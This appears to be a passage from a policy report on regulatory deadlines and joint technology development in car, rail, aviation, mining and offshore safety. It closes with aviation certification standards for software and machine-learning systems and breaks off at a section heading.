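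The history of the airbag rule fits this well, since officials revised it under four presidents in a row. Abeles and colleagues also list carmakers' belief that they could beat the regulation as one of the obstacles to airbags. EPA's head could extend a deadline by a year on his own, and did so more than once, so the contrast with EPA is less sharp than it sounds. But he had to hold hearings first, and the companies had to show that they had tried in good faith to comply. Any longer extension needed a vote in Congress.

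Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave treat the technology as a black box. A carmaker can put a device in a few cars long before suppliers can make it reliably by the million. To study how the technology developed, Lee and colleagues counted successful American patent applications from 1968 to 1998 and found 2,108 for emission control and 6,357 for car safety. Applications of both kinds rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s, when regulators pressed less, and rose again in the 1990s.

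They then tested whether companies patented more in the year after the cost of legally required devices rose, allowing for the overall number of car patents. Airbag patenting did increase, but the relationship was not statistically significant for seat belts or emission control. They attribute the emission control result to low patenting in the 1980s, which pulled down the average, and point to higher patenting in the 1970s and 1990s. That is plausible, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result, and fuel prices and Japanese competition also changed between those decades.

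Lee and colleagues' patent counts mostly support Gerard and Lave's argument, although Lee and colleagues meant to challenge it. If the rules prompted engineers to invent in both fields, a lack of invention probably wasn't what kept airbags out of cars. But patents are poor evidence that a device is ready to sell.

Seat belts are a better rival explanation than weak demand. GM's 10,000 sales suggest that demand was weak, but buyers didn't want to pay for converters either, and carmakers still fitted them. Cars already had seat belts, a cheap substitute for airbags, so each government could believe that persuading people to buckle up would do nearly as much good. The converter had no cheap substitute on a heavy American car. Gerard and Lave are probably right about most of the delay after 1974, when GM had airbags on sale. They are less convincing about the first missed deadline, because the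 court had found a real fault in NHTSA's test.

### Positive train control

Positive train control stops a train when its driver fails to. A computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position and speed, and receives signals and speed limits by radio. It continually calculates the distance the train needs to stop. If the train is about to pass a red signal or enter a curve too fast, the computer warns the driver and then applies the brakes. The system must also protect track workers and stop trains from running through wrongly set points.

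The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American rail accidents but cannot make rules, first recommended automatic control of this kind after two trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. It repeated the advice after many later accidents, and in 1990 added it to its list of most wanted improvements. In 1997 the regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), referred the question to a joint committee of railways, unions and suppliers. The committee agreed on what a system should do but found that its safety benefits would not cover its cost. FRA therefore kept installation voluntary and wrote a performance standard for railways that chose it. A few ran trials, and Amtrak equipped parts of its busiest route.

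On 12 September 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, ran a red signal and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The driver had been sending text messages. Congress was already considering a rail safety bill, and five weeks later the president signed a law that required positive train control by the end of 2015. According to Railway Gazette's *PTC implementation completed, reports FRA*, the requirement covered main lines with intercity or commuter passenger trains, and freight lines that carried both at least 5 million tonnes a year and certain hazardous materials.

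FRA had to carry out the law regardless of the costs and benefits. In its January 2010 rule, it estimated the cost at $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion over 20 years and the safety benefits at $440 million to $674 million, or about one dollar of benefit for every twenty spent. Railways also hoped for commercial benefits, such as running trains closer together, but nobody could say how large these would be.

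The investigators' own figures also suggest that the system wasn't worth its price to society. They counted about 300 deaths over 50 years in accidents that it could have prevented, or six a year. NHTSA values a life at about $14.1 million, so preventing those deaths would be worth around $85 million a year, or $1.7 billion over 20 years. Preventing injuries and damage would add to this, but freight railways alone eventually spent more than $10 billion. The firms that held back before 2008 were therefore not necessarily ignoring harm to other people.

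The engineering was harder than the law's supporters expected. American locomotives regularly run on other companies' track, so a Union Pacific engine had to work with the equipment of every railway whose track it might use. The work eventually involved nearly 100 railways that owned track or ran trains on it, according to METRO Magazine's *FRA Announces Full Implementation of PTC on U.S. Railroads* (2020). The big freight companies agreed on a common system and together bought radio spectrum near 220 megahertz. Commuter railways, which are publicly funded, had to find their own spectrum in crowded cities. In 2013 the communications regulator delayed the installation of more than 20,000 antenna poles for about a year while it decided how to review their effects on historic and tribal sites.

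By 2015 hardly any railway was ready. In May an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia after entering a 50-mile-an-hour curve at 106 miles an hour, killing eight people on a stretch where the new system was not yet working. The railways told Congress that from January they would stop carrying passengers and dangerous chemicals on unequipped lines, because running those services would break the law. At the end of October Congress gave them three more years, until the end of 2018. Railways that had installed all the equipment, acquired the spectrum and trained their staff by then could have up to two more years.

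Nearly all of the railways needed the extra two years. GAO (2020), Congress's auditor, found that by the end of 2019 more than three-quarters of the 42 railways were running the system on their own track or were in advanced testing. It also found that late problems with software and suppliers threatened tight schedules. New York's commuter operator, MTA (2020), for example, reported that software had arrived late.

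Installation was still much faster than in the decades before the law. Positive train control covered about 50,300 route miles in June 2019, or 87% of the total, according to *Next Steps for Positive Train Control Implementation* (Federal Railroad Administration, 2019). By the end of September 2020, only about 223 miles remained (Federal Railroad Administration, 2020). On 29 December, the agency announced that the system was working on all 57,536 required miles, two days before the final deadline and five years after the first (Federal Railroad Administration, 2020).

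This is roughly what theory predicts for a device that depends on other firms having it too. Without the law, some large railways might have equipped their busiest lines by 2020, but it is very unlikely that all of them would have done so, with compatible systems, at a cost twenty times the safety benefit.

### Alcohol detection in cars

Drunk driving is a far larger problem. Crashes involving at least one driver over the legal alcohol limit killed 12,429 people in the United States in 2023, about 30% of all road deaths, according to NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026). American courts already order many convicted drunk drivers to blow into a tube before their car will start. A passive system would check every driver without the driver having to do anything.

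In 2008 NHTSA and a non-profit coalition of carmakers began the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS), a research programme to develop two sensors that any manufacturer could license. One sensor draws in air from around the driver and uses infrared light to measure alcohol and carbon dioxide. The carbon dioxide level shows how much cabin air has diluted the breath, so the system can estimate the alcohol in the driver's lungs. The other sensor shines infrared light into a fingertip on the start button and measures how much the tissue absorbs.

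In November 2021, before developers had finished the work, Congress ordered NHTSA to issue a rule within three years requiring passive technology against impaired driving in new cars. The technology may measure alcohol, watch for signs of impaired driving, or do both, but it must be able to prevent or limit driving. Carmakers would then get two to three years to comply, according to Streetsblog USA's *The Ultimate Solution to Impaired Driving Is Within Reach* (2023).

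NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024) asked for comments in January 2024 and received more than 3,000. The agency then missed the November 2024 deadline. The law allows up to three more years if NHTSA sends Congress a yearly report that explains the delay and gives an expected timetable. The February 2026 report had a heading for the timetable but no date under it. Fix's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026) reported that NHTSA still had not formally proposed a rule by late October.

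The agency's main reason is accuracy. Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year, and NHTSA says that even a system that is 99.9% accurate could make millions to tens of millions of errors. If anything, that estimate is too low, since one error in every thousand trips would be 227 million a year. At that rate, someone who drives three times a day would be wrongly prevented from driving about once a year. Survey estimates put drunk trips at 127 million a year, so nearly two-thirds of the drivers the system stopped would be sober.

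The calculation assumes that the system is equally likely to be wrong about everyone. In practice, a sensor should rarely register someone who has drunk nothing as over the limit, and most of its errors should involve people close to the limit. An average accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a teetotaller would be stranded. Makers could also reduce false stops by setting the sensor to act only well above the limit, but this would let more drunk drivers through.

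Even 227 million false stops might be worth accepting. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, estimates that the technology would eventually save more than 10,000 lives a year, according to the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving, or MADD (2026). At $14.1 million each, those lives would be worth $141 billion, or about $620 for every false stop. Most false stops would probably cost the driver less than that, though stranding someone on the way to hospital could cost far more. The public might also reject the technology long before its costs exceeded its benefits. The 1974 interlock only required people to fasten a seat belt, and Congress banned the requirement within about a year of the first cars reaching showrooms.

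NHTSA largely accepts the evidence carmakers cite in asking for more time. The agency found no system in production that could passively measure whether a driver was over the limit. Several states have put DADSS breath sensors in official vehicles, but the driver still has to blow towards them. Cameras that watch the driver's eyes are increasingly common, though their makers mostly designed them to spot tiredness and distraction. It is unclear what a car should do if it detects a drunk driver at 70 miles an hour, since stopping in a traffic lane may be more dangerous than carrying on. Campaigners reply that suppliers are closer to having the technology ready than this suggests, and a June fact sheet from MADD (2026) lists several that advertise ways of detecting impairment.

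NHTSA must also write a test that lets a manufacturer determine in advance whether its car will pass, a requirement the agency failed to meet with the airbag dummy. It has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but to finish the test it needs to study sensors inside production cars, and no production car has one. Suppliers have little reason to complete an expensive sensor before they know what the test will be.

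The law is now in doubt. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against cutting off money for the rule (House Democratic Whip, *H.R. 7148*, 2026). In May, *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri* (Burlison, 2026) proposed repealing the mandate and replacing it with a provision that the Transportation Secretary "may study" the technology. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would block funds for developing the rule (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch'*, 2026). Opponents call the technology a kill switch and fear that it would give the government or hackers control of private cars.

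### When a deadline speeds development

The deadline in the 2021 alcohol law binds only NHTSA, whereas the other laws penalized railways and carmakers that missed theirs. If NHTSA misses the deadline, it only has to write a report. Carmakers lose nothing while the agency delays, and any company that developed an excellent sensor early would remove the best argument against the rule.

A working product does less to make regulators enforce a deadline than theory suggests. NHTSA retreated on airbags even though GM was selling them and suppliers were willing to make them, and EPA granted a one-year delay after Honda had passed the emissions test. When nobody has a working product, a firm deadline seems to achieve little beyond an extension, as happened with the railways in 2015. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that NHTSA cited slow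 technical progress in November 2026 when it proposed to postpone its automatic braking deadline by two years.

The conditions attached to an extension seem to matter more. In 1973 EPA paired its extra year with interim limits that led carmakers to fit catalytic converters. Congress required railways to install their equipment before they could get the last two years of their extension. Both conditions kept engineers and suppliers working and gave officials a way to distinguish companies that were struggling from those that were stalling. The airbag postponements mostly had no comparable conditions, and carmakers dismantled their existing programmes.

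NHTSA could try something similar with alcohol. It might first require a sensor that only warns the driver, or one that blocks the car only at twice the legal limit, where false stops should be much rarer. A warning alone would not satisfy the 2021 law, and some drunk drivers would ignore it. But requiring a warning sensor would put sensors into millions of production cars, which NHTSA says it needs for its research, and a sober driver who got a false warning could still drive home.

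## Case histories of technology developed jointly

Airliners carry a device that warns pilots of an impending collision and instructs them to climb or descend. As with train control, Congress required it soon after a fatal crash. By then, though, engineers had worked on the problem for three decades, and an airline had flown a prototype on scheduled passenger flights.

### Collision avoidance in the air

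Work on collision-avoidance systems for aircraft began in earnest after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, describes the early attempts in a booklet for pilots and controllers. By the early 1970s, several manufacturers had systems that worked in staged encounters. The FAA and the airlines jointly rejected them because they would have produced too many needless alarms near busy airports. Each system also protected an aircraft only against others with the same equipment, so the first airline to buy one would have gained almost nothing.

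In the mid-1970s engineers found a way around the second problem. All airliners and military aircraft, and many private ones, already carried a transponder, a radio that replies to signals from air traffic control radar. A collision-avoidance system could send similar signals and work out another aircraft's distance from how long the reply took to arrive. The system would then protect even its first buyer against most other aircraft.

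In June 1979, nine months after a collision over San Diego killed 144 people, the FAA told Congress that such surveillance was not technically feasible. Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory were then completing a new surveillance system for the FAA, and they took the testimony as a call to action, according to *Looking Back* (2008), from the laboratory's journal. In 1981 the FAA decided to develop the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), and the laboratory became one of its main designers.

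TCAS estimates when two aircraft will be closest, and how far apart they will then be, if both continue in a straight line. If both figures are small, a voice says "Traffic, traffic" and the pilots look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, TCAS projects the results of climbing and of descending, allowing the pilot five seconds to react. It picks the direction that leaves more room, and then the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough separation. When both aircraft have TCAS, one system chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb", so that the aircraft don't both go the same way.

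Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours in 1982. The pilots could not see its display, but industry observers could, and they recorded how often it gave an alert and whether the advice was sensible. In 1987 Piedmont's pilots flew another 1,200 hours in which they could see the display and were allowed to follow its advice, and they filled in a questionnaire after every alert. United and Northwest then flew nearly finished units from two manufacturers for about 4,500 hours in total. The technical standard came from RTCA, a body in which regulators, manufacturers, airlines and the unions of pilots and controllers agree on specifications for aviation equipment.

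In August 1986 an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. The following year, while these trials were still under way, Congress ordered airlines to fit TCAS. The FAA gave airlines until the end of 1991 to fit it to aircraft with more than 30 seats, and Congress later extended the deadline to the end of 1993. This two-year delay was shorter than the five-year delay for train control.

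The trials had missed some problems. They covered a few thousand hours on a handful of aircraft, which could hardly have shown what would happen when every airliner near a busy airport had the system. Studies of radar data had suggested that 90% of the manoeuvres would move an aircraft less than 300 feet up or down. In service, pilots often moved much further, which disrupted the controllers' plans, and the system gave too many needless alerts at low altitude. RTCA issued revised versions in 1993 and 1997.

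A worse fault in TCAS came to light on 1 July 2002, when a Russian airliner and a cargo jet approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS instructed the Russian crew to climb, but the controller told them to descend and they obeyed him. The cargo crew also descended, as their TCAS instructed, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people. If the TCAS logic had detected that one crew was not complying and told the other to climb, the aircraft would have missed each other. Two aircraft had nearly collided in a similar way in Japan the year before.

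EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, started work on a correction. According to SKYbrary's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2022), RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, agreed on the final version in March 2008. Europe made this version compulsory in 2015, thirteen years after the crash. That was a long time to leave a known fault in a device meant to prevent collisions, although clearer instructions that pilots should obey TCAS over the controller reduced the danger in the meantime.

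*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites simulations in which TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots follow its instructions. The accident record is consistent with a large benefit but cannot confirm these figures. Jets now collide about once every 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundred times less often than in 1970, but radar and air traffic control also improved over that period. Jets fly about 75 million hours a year, so there is roughly one collision every nine years, too few to work out what prevented others.

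### ACAS X: a table of best actions

TCAS still gives many needless alerts. About half of the instructions it issued in the United States went to aircraft that were deliberately passing 500 feet above or below each other in good visibility (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2012). Engineers struggled to fix this because TCAS is built from many if-then rules, and changing one can affect the others in ways that are hard to predict. So Lincoln Laboratory, with FAA funding, designed a successor, ACAS X, that is not built around such rules.

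The designers first described an encounter in five quantities: the difference in height, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are close horizontally, and the last instruction given. Dividing these into steps produces up to 10 million possible situations. For each one, they specified how likely every other situation is to come next if the system issues a given instruction or no instruction. For example, the other aircraft may climb or descend at random, and the pilot may respond at once or after several seconds. Mathematicians call this kind of problem a Markov decision process.

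Next the designers set penalties for events and actions. A near-collision, which they defined as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, carries a large penalty. An alert carries a small one, and strengthening or reversing an alert adds to it. A computer then works backwards from the moment of possible collision to find the action with the lowest total penalty in every situation.

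Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 10,000 points for a collision and 50 for an alert. In one situation, the chance of collision is 2% if the system stays silent and 0.2% if it tells the pilot to climb. The expected penalty is 200 points for staying silent and 50 + 20, or 70, for the instruction, so the computer enters "climb" in the table, with a penalty of 70. A few seconds earlier, there is a 30% chance of the aircraft reaching that situation and a 70% chance of them drifting safely apart. The expected penalty for waiting is 30% of 70, or 21 points, while the penalty for an alert would be at least 50, so the best action is to wait. This delay had no equivalent in TCAS and surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years.

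In 2012 the whole calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer. In flight, ACAS X only looks up the results in a table. Once a second, it estimates the other aircraft's position, allowing for sensor errors, averages the table's penalties for each action over the likely positions, and picks the action with the lowest average.

Engineers fully specified the optimisation that produces the ACAS X table, and the same probabilities and penalties always produce the same table. ACAS X therefore does not use a trained model, although MGHPCC, a computing centre in Massachusetts, describes it as using machine learning. Researchers did fit statistical models to nine months of American radar recordings to generate realistic encounters for testing. Others have experimented with compressing the table into a neural network, which would be a trained model, and regulators would need different evidence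 to approve it.

The designers tested the table by replaying more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had given an alert, and by simulating far more. Near-collisions are so rare that ordinary simulations consist mostly of uneventful flights, so testers can generate dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and then correct the statistics. In the 2012 tests, ACAS X had a 47% lower collision risk than TCAS and gave 40% fewer alerts. But it gave 38% more alerts to aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways, a situation the designers had not modelled. They spent 15 months adjusting the penalties used to compute the table and rerunning the tests.

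Test pilots then flew 279 scripted encounters, and ACAS X flew in ordinary operations across the United States for nine months. Both kinds of trial led to corrections. Katz and colleagues, some of whom helped to design the system, say that the scripted flights were mainly meant to check that the simulations matched reality, and never to prove the system safe. The safety argument is based on the simulations.

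RTCA and EUROCAE published the result as a joint standard that includes the computer code, which is about as specific as a design standard can be. The evidence from the simulations therefore applies to every manufacturer's unit, but any mistake in the code would also affect them all.

Operators have been slow to buy the new collision avoidance system, since an airline with a working, legal TCAS has little reason to replace it early. The FAA's equipment standard took effect in February 2020, and since March 2025 European rules have let larger aircraft carry either system, FlightGlobal reports. AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) found that no European operator had yet deployed the new one. The FAA requires it only on completely new types of aircraft, so a product manager at the manufacturer ACSS does not expect to see it on airliners until 2035 to 2040.

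### Cockpit displays after the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided beside Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The jet's collision avoidance system, TCAS, had given a "Traffic, traffic" warning about 20 seconds earlier. It could not tell the pilots to climb because TCAS does not issue such instructions close to the ground. According to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the warning did not help because the pilots were busy lining up with the runway, the helicopter's lights were lost among the city's, and the pilots' training forbade them to manoeuvre on a warning alone.

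Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates both air and rail accidents. The NTSB wants more aircraft to carry ADS-B In. Since 2020, aircraft in busy American airspace have had to carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their satellite-derived position about once a second. ADS-B In, which is optional, receives those broadcasts and shows the traffic on a cockpit display.

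Homendy has said the collision would not have happened if both aircraft had carried ADS-B In, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). She may be right, but the helicopter was not broadcasting its position, so a receiver in the jet could not have picked it up directly. A receiver in the helicopter would have shown the jet. In a letter to Congress, the NTSB said, more modestly, that the technology would have given both crews extra time and helped them find each other.

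The president of one avionics manufacturer told AIN that airlines had each waited for the others to buy, because the equipment's benefit to one airline depends on how many others have it. This is a good explanation for some uses, such as spacing aircraft closely on approach, but a weaker one for collision warnings, because a receiver can detect any aircraft with ADS-B Out, which nearly all aircraft around busy airports have had since 2020.

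Cost and ignorance probably explain more of why many airlines have not fitted ADS-B In. Acron Aviation, whose subsidiary ACSS sells the equipment, surveyed 100 leaders of American airlines. Of these, 38% named cost as a barrier, 26% named the lack of a mandate, and a third did not understand the difference between ADS-B Out and ADS-B In. Suppliers had marketed ADS-B In mainly as a way to save fuel. In a trial at Dallas-Fort Worth, American Airlines cut the average gap between arrivals by 12 seconds and saved 490,000 pounds of fuel in the first year. Yet fewer than half of the leaders surveyed said their airline had fitted ADS-B In to any aircraft.

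In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In. The House passed a rival bill, the ALERT Act, in the spring of 2026. The NTSB had opposed the House bill as introduced because it did not cover every aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out. After months of work on a compromise, the two chambers settled the civilian terms by 17 November, as Funk reported in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026), and the military terms three weeks later.

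*Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) describes an agreement that congressional leaders announced on 7 December. Every aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out would also need ADS-B In by the end of 2031. Military aircraft could no longer switch off their broadcasts on routine flights, and the FAA would have to plan for wider use of ACAS X. The sponsors expected to attach the text to a larger year-end bill, but Congress had not yet voted on it, so the law still required only ADS-B Out. In Acron's survey, 86% of respondents said they could comply within three years. The deadline would make airlines buy existing equipment and would not require anyone to develop new technology.

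### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

In 1996 two American airliners crashed within ten weeks of each other, killing 340 people. In response, a White House commission set a target of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years. The FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to meet it. The team's members agree on safety measures and promise to adopt them, though the team cannot make rules.

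To choose the measures, the team needs to know about mistakes that did not cause a crash. Airlines routinely download data from their aircraft that show, for instance, how often pilots approach a runway too fast. Pilots and other staff also report their own errors to committees made up of one member each from the airline, the union and FAA. FAA agrees not to punish people for errors it learns about in these ways, unless they broke the law deliberately or committed a crime. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, removes the names and pools the data, so an airline can compare itself with the industry average but cannot look up a competitor's data.

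Participating operators account for 99% of American commercial airline operations, according to FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*. This strongly supports the idea that companies will share embarrassing data if the regulator promises not to use it as evidence against the people involved. The unions' seats on the committees probably helped too, since pilots had the most to lose.

Joint working groups study accidents and pooled data, list what went wrong and propose remedies. They then score each remedy on how much risk it would remove and how practical it is. To decide which kinds of accident matter most, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team counts deaths in "full planeload equivalents". A crash that kills everyone on board counts as 1, and one that kills a quarter counts as 0.25. Its *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) puts the total for those years at 13.9 planeloads in 65 accidents.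 Members have adopted more than 100 measures, including terrain warnings in the cockpit and better training in recovering from a loss of control.

The FAA says that fatality risk in American commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and credits the team's work along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. The figure is a before-and-after comparison of risk relative to the amount of flying, with no comparison group. It also depends on very few accidents. A fall from the equivalent of 12 full airliners lost to 2, for example, would be 83%, but one more loss at the end of the period would make it 75%. The target also dates from just after an unusually bad year, so some improvement was likely anyway.

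Flying was also becoming safer worldwide. Arnold Barnett of MIT calculates that the global risk of death per boarding has fallen by about 7% a year, halving every decade, MIT News reports. If American risk would also have halved without the team, an 83% fall left it about two-thirds lower than expected. Voluntary cooperation does not account for all of that difference, because the FAA made terrain warnings compulsory during the same years. But foreign airlines adopted many of the same measures, so comparing America with the worldwide trend hides part of the benefit. The team very likely saved lives, but nobody can say how much of the 83% fall it caused.

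The Washington collision exposed a weakness in the arrangement. NTSB found that between October 2021 and December 2024, a helicopter and an airliner near that airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other more than 15,000 times. FAA had the data, and Homendy lists the failure of FAA and the Army to share and analyse such data among the safety problems behind the crash. Protection from punishment persuades people to hand over information, but someone must still analyse it and act on it, in this case by moving the helicopter route.

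### The coal dust monitor

Coal miners who breathe too much dust can develop black lung, an incurable disease. A 1969 law required American mines to keep dust below a limit, and mines checked the level by having miners wear a pump that drew air through a filter. A laboratory weighed the filter and sent back a result days or weeks later, too late for the miner to do anything about that shift. Some operators also tampered with the samples. In 1996 a federal advisory committee recommended continuous monitoring.

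The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a government research body that cannot make rules, led the development of a wearable dust monitor for miners. It worked with the miners' union, associations of mine operators, and the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which regulates mines. A private instrument company built the device, which has a small filter on the tip of a vibrating hollow tube. As dust collects, the filter gets heavier and the tube vibrates more slowly. The monitor uses this change to calculate the mass of dust and displays the miner's exposure during the shift.

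In 2006 NIOSH published laboratory tests showing with 95% confidence that the monitor's individual readings were within 25% of reference measurements. Miners also wore the monitor underground alongside conventional samplers. It was about as accurate and reliable as those samplers, and miners found it about as acceptable. Some used the readings to find a less dusty place to stand, which the conventional samplers could not help them do.

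MSHA's rule of May 2014 required underground coal mines to use the monitor for miners in the dustiest jobs from February 2016. It also lowered the dust limit from 2.0 to 1.5 milligrams per cubic metre from August 2016. The National Mining Association, which represents operators and had supported the monitor's development, challenged the rule in court and lost. The industry objected mostly to the lower limit and to how MSHA would use the readings, which helped miners avoid dust but also gave inspectors better evidence.

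The partnership produced a working device before the law required one, but twenty years passed between the committee's recommendation and compulsory use. It is too early to tell how much disease the monitor prevents. Black lung usually takes ten years or more to appear, and the lower dust limit took effect in the same year that the monitor became compulsory. The monitor also weighs all fine dust together, so it cannot show when the dust is high in silica, which is much more harmful than coal.

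### Deepwater Horizon and industry-written rules

Joint development can leave a regulator dependent on the companies it is supposed to check. This can happen without the lobbying for favourable rules that theories of capture describe, if no one outside the companies knows how the equipment works. Critics' best example is the American offshore oil industry.

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked for 87 days. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had written into its regulations dozens of standards from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which is also the industry's main lobby group. In 1991 the regulator considered requiring every offshore operator to have a safety management programme. API wrote a voluntary version instead, and the regulator left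 it voluntary until after the disaster.

In January 2011, the presidential commission on the spill blamed bad management at BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean, but it also found that the regulator lacked the money, technical expertise and political independence to do its job. The commission thought that API's lobbying compromised its role as a standard-setter, and that its safety standards tended to reflect what every member would accept rather than the industry's best practice. Shortly before the blowout, for example, the crew misread a pressure test and wrongly concluded that the well was sealed. No federal rule required that test, and no industry standard explained how to carry it out or interpret the result.

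The government broke up the Minerals Management Service, which had collected royalties from the same companies whose safety it regulated, and gave safety regulation to a separate agency. New rules in October 2010 required the pressure test and an independent check that the blowout preventer, the stack of valves on the seabed, could cut the drill pipe and close the well. Another rule finally made safety management programmes compulsory, largely by adopting API's voluntary version by reference.

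Defenders of the old system reply that the regulator had no real alternative. Drilling had moved into much deeper water within about twenty years, the engineers who understood it worked for the companies, and the government could not match their salaries. Under a 1996 federal law, agencies must also use standards from private bodies where practical. The adoption of API's text after the disaster suggests that the defenders have a point, since even a government determined to be tougher had no better text ready.

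A regulator can pay for expertise that it lacks. FAA hired Lincoln Laboratory, which had no equipment to sell, to work on the design of TCAS, and MSHA could rely on NIOSH. Both regulators used industry's knowledge and let companies help write the specifications, but they also had test results from people who worked for neither the manufacturers nor the operators. Unions, whose members would be hurt if the devices failed, also took part. These arrangements give officials a way to find out when a company is wrong, but they don't guarantee good regulation, as FAA's reliance on Boeing before the two 737 MAX crashes showed.

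A lack of expertise cannot explain everything that went wrong offshore. Before the disaster, the regulator already required companies to submit proof that their blowout preventer could cut the drill pipe. The official who approved BP's application testified in May 2010 that he had not asked for that proof.

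## Standards and approval documents for AI-based safety tools

Standards and approval documents record what regulators and companies have agreed to require. They don't show whether those requirements work or, as with BP's blowout preventer, whether anyone enforces them. Missed publication dates often show where the parties couldn't agree. The documents still matter a good deal for AI-based safety tools, because suppliers have little reason to collect proof until they know what a regulator will accept.

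### How aviation approves ordinary software

Makers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, a standard that RTCA published in 2011 and EUROCAE issues as ED-12C. It grades software by the worst that could happen if the software failed, from Level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, down to Level E, where a failure would not affect safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, while Level D software must meet only 26.

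Suppose an aircraft must warn the pilots if it descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. Engineers break this requirement into more detailed ones, write code for each, and record which code implements which requirement. For the more critical software levels, an inspector can trace any piece of code to the requirement that justifies it, or trace a requirement to its code and tests. Testers also measure which code ran during the tests. If some of it never ran, they have missed a test or a requirement, or the code shouldn't be there. At Level A, the tests must also show that height and wheel position can each switch the warning on or off while the other stays the same.

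DO-178C assumes that people who carefully trace and test everything will leave few dangerous mistakes in the code, and it sets no failure rate. The accident record is consistent with this assumption, since investigators have traced hardly any airliner crashes to code that departed from its requirements. But the method offers much less protection if the requirements are wrong.

### Why a trained model does not fit

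A neural network learns to recognise a runway from example pictures instead of following a rule written by an engineer. A computer adjusts the network's many thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, until it gives the right answers on those examples. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains why the checks in DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, don't work for such a network. An inspector cannot trace a weight back to a requirement. Measuring which code ran is also useless, because every part of the network plays some role in every answer, so a single picture can produce 100% coverage.

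An AI model is hard to assess because nobody can be sure what it will do with a picture that hasn't been tried, not really because it behaves randomly. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page describes AI as "fundamentally non-deterministic", but a model whose weights no longer change will normally give the same answer to the same picture every time.

### EASA's guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has tried to replace tracing through code with "learning assurance", meaning evidence about the data, the training and the finished model. EASA (2026) sorts uses of AI by how much authority the system has. A Level 0 system processes information with no link to a decision. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system acts under a person's oversight, and a Level 3 system may act with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from DO-178C's lettered levels, which depend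 on how much harm a failure could do.

A camera that helps pilots find the runway, for example, would be Level 1. The developer first defines the conditions in which it must work, such as the range of visibility, the angle of approach and the types of runway. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), this definition also governs which data the developer collects. If the camera must work at dusk in rain, the developer needs pictures taken at dusk in rain, not just separate pictures of each condition.

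The developer must then check that the pictures are complete, accurate and correctly labelled, and keep separate sets for training and testing. It records how it produced each version of the model, so that an auditor can trace an odd result back to the data. It measures the model's performance on new pictures and checks that small disturbances, such as slight image noise, do not change the output. EASA also asks for a numerical estimate of how much worse the model might perform on new data than in the tests. Because the developer trains the model on powerful computers but runs it on a small one in the aircraft, it must also show that the transfer has not changed the model's behaviour.

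The hardest of these demands to meet is probably the number for performance on new data. EASA funded a research project partly to find practical ways of producing this number, and the project published its *MLEAP Final Report* in 2024. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency will at first accept only models that developers train on labelled examples before use, and none in functions at Levels A or B.

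The FAA started from a single product instead. Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company chose a Level D function so that a mistake would do little harm while it and the FAA worked out what evidence to use. Collins described the network, its intended operating conditions, the training data and the test results, and the FAA agreed in a formal paper on how the company could show compliance. The case is a useful precedent, but it gives little indication of how the FAA would treat a network whose failure could crash an aircraft.

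### A standard that keeps slipping

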